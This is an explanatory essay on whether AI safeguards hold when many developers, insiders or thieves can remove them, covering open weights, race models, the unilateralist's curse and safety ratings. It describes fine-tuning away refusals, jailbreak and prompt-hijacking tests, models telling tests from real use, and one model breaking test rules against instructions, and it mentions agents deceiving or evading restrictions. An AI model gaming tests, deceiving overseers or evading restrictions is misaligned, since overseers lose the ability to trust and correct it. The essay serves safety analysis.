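# Can AI safeguards survive when many developers and insiders could remove them?

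## What are the safeguards, and who is in a position to remove them?

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing an AI system, or stops the system from acting outside human control. Developers train some safeguards into the model and run others as filters and monitoring around it. Companies add rules about testing and release, and governments add laws. A safeguard lasts only as long as everyone who might remove it either chooses not to or is unable to. Many people are in a position to remove one, because many organisations in several countries build advanced AI, some of them publish their models for anyone to alter, and all of them employ staff who can change the models they keep private.

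A sequence of events in 2026 illustrates the difficulty fairly clearly. It began on 7 April, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic withheld the model because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them (exploits) without human help. The company gave access to a group of large launch partners and, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Mythos #2*, to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders patch the flaws before attackers had a model that could exploit them.

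The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, set Mythos Preview a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had done that before. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test doesn't show how the model would fare against a well-guarded company.

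On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so it held back the downloadable version for two weeks of further safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then published the model. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted an ability to vetted users, anyone with the hardware could have something close to it without being vetted.

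Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 include screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a second opinion is useful. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm.

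Z.ai also defended publishing, arguing that small security teams and volunteers who work on open-source software need advanced defensive tools as much as large companies do, and that a few closed developers should not control those tools. Fasano and colleagues concede part of this, since the same abilities help people who secure systems.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's restriction protected less than it seemed to. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE took code from Anthropic's public examples and gave it to eight other models, including a small open model that costs eleven cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But Fort had given the models the relevant snippet. Finding the faulty lines in a whole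 operating system and turning them into a working attack is harder. In July, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, told the trade publication SC Media that still no open model came close to Mythos at that task (*More Mythos-like models are coming*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

Anthropic's restriction covered only its own model. It came to matter less because another company, under no obligation to Anthropic, built a similar model and made a different choice about restricting it.

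### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training software starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves.

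A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers send it requests through a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists advantages of open-weight models: a hospital or a bank can run one privately without sending data to the developer, the developer cannot change or withdraw a model that people are already using, and certain kinds of safety research need access to the weights. The disadvantage is that anyone who downloads the weights can use fine-tuning, one of the tools developers use to put good behaviour into a model, to take that behaviour out.

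### Where a safeguard sits

The sharpest way to sort safeguards is by location, because location decides who can reach them.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes two main sorts. Refusal training shows a model examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters (or another AI system applying written principles) prefer. This leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and changes only whether the model gives it out. Data filtering removes documents about, say, weapons development before training begins, so that the model never learns from them. Filtering has two drawbacks. It can remove useful knowledge, since the biology that helps someone alter a pathogen also helps someone design a vaccine, and a model can sometimes piece together what was removed from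 the harmless material that remains. A third method, "unlearning", tries to delete particular knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that modest fine-tuning may bring it back.

Other safeguards are ordinary software that runs around the model on the developer's servers. A filter, often a second, smaller AI model, checks each request and answer and blocks harmful ones. Developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests, and staff ban accounts that misuse the model. Developers use identity checks and access tiers to control who gets in. Project Glasswing was a safeguard of this sort, and SC Media reported that OpenAI likewise reserves the strongest cyber abilities of its GPT-5.6 model for vetted users. For AI systems that act on their own, a sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, limits which files and networks the system can access.

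Developers can turn all of these safeguards off, and there are good reasons for that. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with closed American models, it tested the American ones with the surrounding safeguards disabled, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The versions on sale keep those safeguards on, so a developer's servers can evidently run the same model with or without them.

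Other safeguards are organisational: tests before release, rules about what the company will do if a test goes badly, and security to keep the weights from leaking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Usually, the developer checks whether a model has crossed some threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds protections and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These safeguards sometimes change what a company does. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Z.ai's two-week delay is another example. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a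 dangerous ability.

Law is the last location for safeguards, and so far the least developed. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legally required. Governments can also remove the restrictions they impose. For example, the US government used an export control directive to restrict access to the latest versions of Mythos and had lifted it by July, according to SC Media.

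Developers stack these measures, expecting one layer to catch what another misses. This is sensible when the layers fail independently, but anyone who runs a copy of the weights outside the developer's servers bypasses every layer that runs on those servers at once.

### How a safeguard is lost

There are four ways to end up with a capable model and no safeguard, and they call for different remedies.

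Even a developer with no malice may never install a safeguard. It may think the danger is small, lack the money or expertise, or believe (as Z.ai does about cyber-defence) that wide access does more good than harm.

Somebody may strip a safeguard from a published model. Removing refusal training takes little work. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo it. Sometimes removal isn't even necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

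An insider or the owner could remove a safeguard. An engineer with the right permissions can turn off a filter or copy out the weights, and an executive can waive a release rule or order the filter off for a favoured customer. The executive's case is more awkward because it may not break any rule.

Finally, a thief may copy the weights. The copy includes whatever training put into them, but none of the filters, monitoring or account checks. The thief is then in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

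The table shows how each of these four losses affects each type of safeguard. The entries for published models are based on accounts by AISI and the Frontier Model Forum. The other entries are inferences from where each safeguard is located.

| Safeguard | A developer never installs it | Someone strips a published model | An insider or the owner removes it | A thief takes a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
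| Refusal training | Absent | Lost; fine-tuning reverses it | Lost if that person can retrain the model | Arrives with the copy, then as easy to strip as in a published model |
| Filtered training data | Absent | Survives in part; the user must supply the missing knowledge | Survives in the existing model; the next one may lack it | Survives in part |
| Filters and monitoring | Absent | Lost | Lost while switched off | Lost |
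| Account bans and access tiers | Absent | Lost | Lost for whomever the insider lets in | Lost |
| Testing, release rules, security | Absent | Too late for this model; still govern the next | Lost if the owner can waive them | Security has failed; the rules do not reach the thief |
| Law | Survives if it covers that developer | Survives on paper; hard to enforce on private machines | Survives unless the state repeals it | Survives if the state can find and reach the thief |

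No safeguard in the table holds up in every column. Filtering the training data holds up best once people outside the developer have the weights, and law is the only safeguard listed that can constrain a developer who never wanted one.

The losses also differ in whether anyone can reverse them. A company that switches off a filter can switch it on again, though it cannot undo what happened in between. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, and those people can pass the weights on and run the model unobserved. This is why AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible where a model has dangerous abilities.

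### Misuse, and AI that acts on its own

The danger discussed so far is a person with bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues separate this from malfunctions, which include loss of control, where an AI system does things that nobody asked for and nobody can easily stop. The same safeguards often protect against both. For example, a monitor that reads a model's outputs can look for signs that a user is asking how to make a bomb or that the model is trying to escape its sandbox. But losing one copy of a model has different consequences for misuse than for loss of control.

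Someone who wants to misuse AI will use the least guarded model that is good enough for the job. If he can get one capable copy without safeguards, the other models' refusals won't stop him. He is still limited by his skill and money, and by whether defenders have patched their systems first.

People who strip a model's safeguards usually don't want it to act on its own. A criminal who wants ransomware, for example, has good reason to want a model that does only what he says. But he probably runs no monitoring and no proper sandbox, so if the model tends to overstep its instructions, he is less likely to catch it. Some models do overstep. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after explicit instructions not to, and so reached right answers by breaking the rules of the test. This falls far short of escaping human control. The Straits Times notes that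 Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control, in contrast to incidents at American companies.

Those American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed. So for now, the safeguards that matter most against runaway AI are probably the ones inside the leading developers, and insiders and owners are best placed to remove them. Published models and careless developers matter more for misuse. This distinction would disappear if a model became able to spread by itself or do irreparable damage, because a single unguarded copy in anyone's hands would then be enough to cause either kind of disaster.

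### Where the question came from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described half of this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before any of these models existed. If several projects are racing to build a machine far more capable than people, each has reason to skimp on safety, because a rival may finish first while it takes precautions. This pressure affects even a team that would rather be careful. Bostrom listed the closeness of the race and the number of competitors among the factors that determine how severe the pressure gets.

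In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can, will kill everyone. He argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build such a system, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving and being published. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well. If he is right, a careful leader can only delay the danger, even if it resists all the pressures Bostrom describes.

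Mythos and GLM-5.3 fit Yudkowsky's point about timing rather well, with a gap closer to five months than two years. But they fit it for only one ability, writing software exploits, and GLM-5.3 came close to the leading model on some tests while staying well behind on others. It completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar set. Neither model is evidence for or against his much larger claim that the ability that spreads will one day be a lethal one.

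## Does having more developers make a failure more likely?

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of a serious safeguard failure in any one year, independent of the others. The chance that all n developers avoid one is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 10% for five developers and about 45% for 30. Nobody has measured the real risk, and 2% is only an illustration. But for any small individual risk p, the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, at first rises almost in proportion to the number of developers, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

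The number of developers depends on how good a model has to be to count. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, uses a broad sample from the research group Epoch AI, in which Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones released 68. The paper gives the developers a score of around 490 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Twenty developers of equal size would score 500. For twenty developers, the formula for the chance of a failure gives 33%.

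The formula treats all developers as equally careful, which they aren't. If one of five developers runs a 20% risk and the others run 2% each, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. Adding a sixth careful developer raises it to 28%, while halving the careless one's risk cuts it to 17%. So when standards differ a lot, the number of developers is a poor guide to the chance of a failure.

The other weak point is the assumption that developers fail independently. They hire from the same small pool of people, read the same papers and use similar methods, so they probably share blind spots. Suppose half of each developer's 2% annual risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a shared flaw that makes them all fail at once. The chance that at least one of 30 developers fails in a year drops from 45% to 27%, but the chance that a particular five all fail in the same year rises from about three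 in a billion to one in a hundred.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a single failure does. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, then having fewer separate chances of one is what counts, and shared mistakes are the lesser evil. If the world can absorb one failure as long as other developers' systems keep working, a flaw common to all of them is the thing to fear. (A shared standard may also just be a good one, which lowers p for everybody.)

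Similarity between developers can also change how they behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy. In the model, a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. But firms can also be tempted to wait and let rivals do the risky experimenting.

That result points to a larger limitation of the formula, which keeps p fixed as developers enter even though a new entrant might well change how the others act.

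### Developers who mean well and disagree

Having more developers can make a failure more likely even if none of them is careless or greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of actors who could each do something that affects everyone, and who each want to do it only if it would be good on balance. Each actor has to estimate whether it would be, and their estimates contain errors.

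Suppose publishing a model's weights has a true value to the world of −1, so that publishing is a mistake. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. That takes an error of more than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with 30 it is over 99%.

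The estimates in this example are right on average, but the most optimistic one determines the outcome. The more estimates there are, the more the highest one tends to exceed the true value. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value the most.

Bostrom and colleagues give real cases. Plenty of people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. In the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all had kept it secret. Staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more damage than disclosure would.

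Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3, after Anthropic had withheld a similar ability, has the same structure. The curse implies that if publishing was a mistake, at least one of many developers was likely to make it, but it doesn't show which company was wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI development as a whole, where the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

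Real developers differ from those in the example in two ways, one that raises the chance of publication and one that lowers it. First, they have commercial reasons to publish. If each developer adds a private benefit of half a unit to its honest estimate, the chance that at least one of the five publishes rises from 58% to 84%. Second, they look at much the same evidence, so their errors are correlated. If all five made an identical error, they would behave like a single developer, and the chance would fall from 58% to 16%.

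Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The obvious way to do this is to pool evidence and discuss it, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share.

Actors who can't talk to each other can instead require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when good and bad initiatives are equally common and the true values have the same spread as the errors in the estimates. Someone acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. In the publishing example, this higher threshold lowers the chance that at least one of four developers makes the mistake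 from about 50% to 9%. It rarely prevents publication when publishing is a good idea. At a true value of +1, at least one developer still publishes 94% of the time.

The last option is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors might hold a majority vote, or follow the law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February. Following national law helps less when the actors are in different countries, because the curse then applies to the countries, and the one with the most optimistic view of the technology is the most likely to allow it. A vote requires deciding who gets a say. If only the owners of frontier models could vote, that would exclude most of the people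 a release affects, as well as some organisations that don't have a model only because they thought building one was a bad idea.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics but argues that sensible people would not naively follow their own judgement. A developer's choice to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others presumably saw reasons not to, so a developer with a favourable impression should doubt it. But if every developer held back for this reason, their silence would carry no information and there would be no grounds for the doubt. The reasoning is stable only when each developer with a favourable impression publishes some of the time.

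*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives an example with 15 people, each of whom has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do harm. If each person acts rationally, those with a favourable impression publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper is then published about 43% of the time, and adding more people barely changes that. If all 15 simply followed their impressions, it would be published 99% of the time, and if they took a majority vote, less than 2% of the time. Acting rationally on their own therefore reduces the risk, but conferring reduces it much more. The example also requires that everyone wants the same thing, which is a strong assumption for companies competing for customers.

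Another difficulty is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to the group already hold people back more than enough. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards independence more than it once did.

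That reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the historical question. The better answer for AI is that the heroes on these lists were mostly exposing or resisting a wrong, and some faced people who did not share their idea of the common good at all. Publishing a dangerous model is different, and the developer can't take the model back.

Stuart Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, thought that society usually copes with the unilateralist's curse (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016). For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thought the curse is a problem where no such checks exist, which he said happens with rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three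 categories.

### Developers who race

A developer may also knowingly take a bad risk because a rival might build transformative AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams in such a race.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

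When teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, a team that lowers its safety a little raises its chance of winning by an amount that doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. But its lower safety does harm only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. So a team's expected harm from cutting corners shrinks as others join, while the benefit stays the same. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, each picks a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. The number of teams is n, e is enmity, and μ is the range over which capability varies. Teams take almost no precautions when μ is close to zero, but when it is large, skill mostly decides the race and they gain little from taking risks.

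The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when capability varies four times as much as safety can (μ = 4).

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 27% |

In every row, failure is considerably more likely with five teams than with two. Halving the enmity offsets most or all of that increase, so making rivals less hostile can reduce the risk about as much as removing three of them.

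Surprisingly, teams that know more are more dangerous here. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead of close rivals, and with five teams there is usually at least one. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins. Extra teams add danger in every case but one. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

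The model assumes that the race ends when one team wins, so the losers' carelessness never hurts anyone. This makes it a poor guide to misuse. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Later work has changed these and other assumptions, and the effect of the number of teams depends on which ones are changed.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every developer finishes its product and competes with it. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses set the risk for all. A developer that is stricter than some rival therefore weakens its own product without making the world safer, so all developers end up equally lax, at a level that depends only on the most reckless one. Polborn finds that recklessness is greatest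 with two competitors and falls as more join, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner among many. The incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of competitors, which gives 0.25 for two and 0.09 for ten.

This is a counterexample to the idea that more players always make things worse, but Polborn keeps the most reckless player the same while adding others. A newcomer more reckless than anyone already there would set a new level of risk for everybody, and this becomes more likely as more players join.

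A year later, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the opposite result. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if artificial general intelligence arrives. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

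Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar situation, in which a lab gets the whole benefit of going faster but counts only its share of the danger. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These are not forecasts, because the 75% comes from a scenario by a group called the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other inputs so that three racing labs would reproduce it. The rise in risk is more informative than the exact percentages. In another version, where each new lab also adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as rivals multiply, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, up to five.

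Even two developers may be enough to create a dangerous race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose when to race and when to pause while safety research catches up. It finds that racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

None of this is evidence about actual AI companies. The closest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified AI race. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Their behaviour supports the basic mechanism, although volunteers in a game aren't chief executives. It also suggests that the developers to worry about are those who are behind, and a larger field has more of them.

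### When the least careful developer decides

Whether one careless developer can make a safeguard fail for everyone depends on what the safeguard is for. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Weakest-link goods depend on the smallest contribution, as when several landowners each maintain a stretch of sea wall around an island and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Additive goods, like clean air, depend on the total of everyone's contributions. Best-shot goods depend on the single best effort, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine that serves everyone.

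Suppose each developer's level of care is a random number between 0 and 1. With five developers, the lowest level will average 0.17 and the highest 0.83. With 30, they will average 0.03 and 0.97. The average over all developers stays at 0.5. So adding developers makes a weakest-link good worse and a best-shot good better, but doesn't change the average contribution to an additive good.

Refusal training and account checks are mostly weakest-link protections against misuse, because criminals can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. But a badly guarded model weakens protection against exploits only if it can write a working one. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos therefore became part of a weakest-link problem only as GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos.

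The harm from ordinary accidents is closer to additive. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the harm falls mainly on that customer, and each developer that improves its own safeguards reduces the total. Loss of control is similar if people can contain each incident, but it is a weakest-link problem if they can't. Safety research is a best-shot good if whoever makes a discovery shares it, because a better way to detect deception in a model, or a patch for a widely used program, has to be found only once.

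As Polborn summarises it, Hirshleifer concluded that people provide more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. A landowner who lets his stretch of wall crumble can't rely on his neighbours' walls, so he has a reason to match them. Polborn objects that Hirshleifer's contributors weren't competing with each other. An AI developer that matches the others' restraint gives up a chance to beat them. If the advantage from being slightly ahead is large enough, every developer drops all restraint, even when they all care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

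### The case for many developers

So far, having fewer developers looks mostly safer. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument for the opposite view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals that governments should license the most capable models. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can't be made safe against every misuse, so the only way to prevent misuse is to limit the public to a narrow, controlled service. People inside the company would still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, those people would, in his view, have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

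Howard expects such an advantage to attract the wrong people. Those who want power will try to get jobs at the companies that hold the models or the agencies that license them, and others will steal the weights or bribe someone for a copy. The rest of society won't have comparable tools to defend itself. One dominant developer is also a single point of failure, and outsiders can't look for flaws in a model they can't examine. He would rather regulate what people do with AI and let a wide range of experts use the best models to find and counter threats.

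The argument about checking is stronger than the simple formula suggests. Suppose each developer has a 2% risk of failure, and each rival has a 20% chance of spotting a given fatal flaw in time for the developer to fix it. With five developers, checking cuts the chance of at least one failure from 10% to 4%. With 30, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which is lower than the 2% for a single developer. Rivals do check each other, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, and they have a commercial reason to check thoroughly.

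But the calculation holds only if the checks are independent and the developer acts on them. A developer may not care what its rivals find, or may hear of a flaw only after publishing the weights, when it is too late to fix. Independent testers with proper access could also do much of the checking, so it doesn't require thirty frontier developers.

Howard replies to the fear of misuse that most people aren't "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. That's true, and it helps with best-shot goods such as finding and patching software flaws. It doesn't help where one malicious user with one capable model can do terrible harm, because the risk then depends on the number of malicious people rather than their share of the population.

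His argument also conflates how many organisations develop frontier models with how many people hold one. A dozen companies that all kept their weights private would race each other and leave nearly everyone else dependent on them. With only two companies, both publishing everything, access would spread widely and there would be far fewer competitors in the race.

Gan's model gives openness some unexpected support. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan notes that in practice labs publish after a delay and keep some research private. The model also covers only AI that escapes control, not criminals who download what the labs publish.

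The risk of concentrated power is harder to address because the race models mostly leave it out. They score outcomes by catastrophes and, in some cases, profits, so a world scores well even if one company wins safely and then dominates everyone else, or if a handful of insiders use the winning system to seize control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists concentrated power as a danger in its own right and racing as something that makes every danger worse. Anyone who accepts both claims can't simply recommend mergers, which might reduce racing but would also concentrate power.

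Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest consolidation as one possible remedy, but they also propose a publicly funded developer that would put safety ahead of speed. This would add a competitor but could still lower the risk, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful. It would also give the public some access to the technology without relying on a private company, though Howard's concern about who controls the government would still apply.

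## How far do safety standards differ, and do lax developers pull careful ones down?

One careless developer can add more risk than several careful ones, so the overall risk depends heavily on how much developers' safety standards differ. Nobody has measured how likely each company is to suffer a safeguard failure. The available evidence consists of ratings of what companies disclose and tests of how their models respond to harmful requests.

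The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey sent to the companies. Each score is the average of the experts' assessments on the American grading scale, where an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4.

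| Company | Score | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
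| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | F | F |

Safety standards differ widely between companies, and the differences don't follow national borders. The three failing companies are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), and two Chinese companies got better marks than Meta on current harms. Even the most careful companies got no more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

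But the index partly measures how much a company discloses, since ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), and they are also the bottom four in the table. Probably companies that take few precautions have little to report, and the experts also marked them down for silence.

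Axios also notes that several of the experts are known for serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can build in whatever controls they need. That's a fair point about customers who want controls, but it doesn't address those who want none. Z.ai also publishes weights and scored more than twice as high, so openness alone can't explain Mistral's place at the bottom.

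For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recorded which elements appeared in each of the twelve policies that companies had published. All twelve describe precautions for releasing a model, and eleven describe security for the model's weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and only seven commit the company to testing hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, and Mistral isn't among them.

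A count like this can include clauses that have no effect. METR counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Testing the models instead

Tests of the models themselves don't rely on developers' written promises, but they cover only safeguards that a tester can reach by sending requests. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the most detailed comparison of a Chinese open-weight model with American closed ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own servers and compared it with the publicly available versions of the American models, including their filters.

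CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But when CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, with no stated bad intent, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

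GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model is processing for someone else. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

CAISI left the model's refusal training in place and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The comparison is also weak evidence of how Z.ai's own service responds to customers, because CAISI didn't use that service.

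The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, introduced on 1 December in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), applies a similar method to many more models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common tricks for getting round refusals. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would be useless, but it gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally, without any separate filters. This gives a realistic picture of what a motivated criminal would face at first, but doesn't cover what he could do later by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

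The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits manipulation and bias, where people disagree about the right answer. A refusal score also doesn't measure whether a company would delay a dangerous model or protect its weights from theft. A company could do very well on this index and badly on the Future of Life Institute's, or the reverse.

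### What Chinese developers test and don't publish

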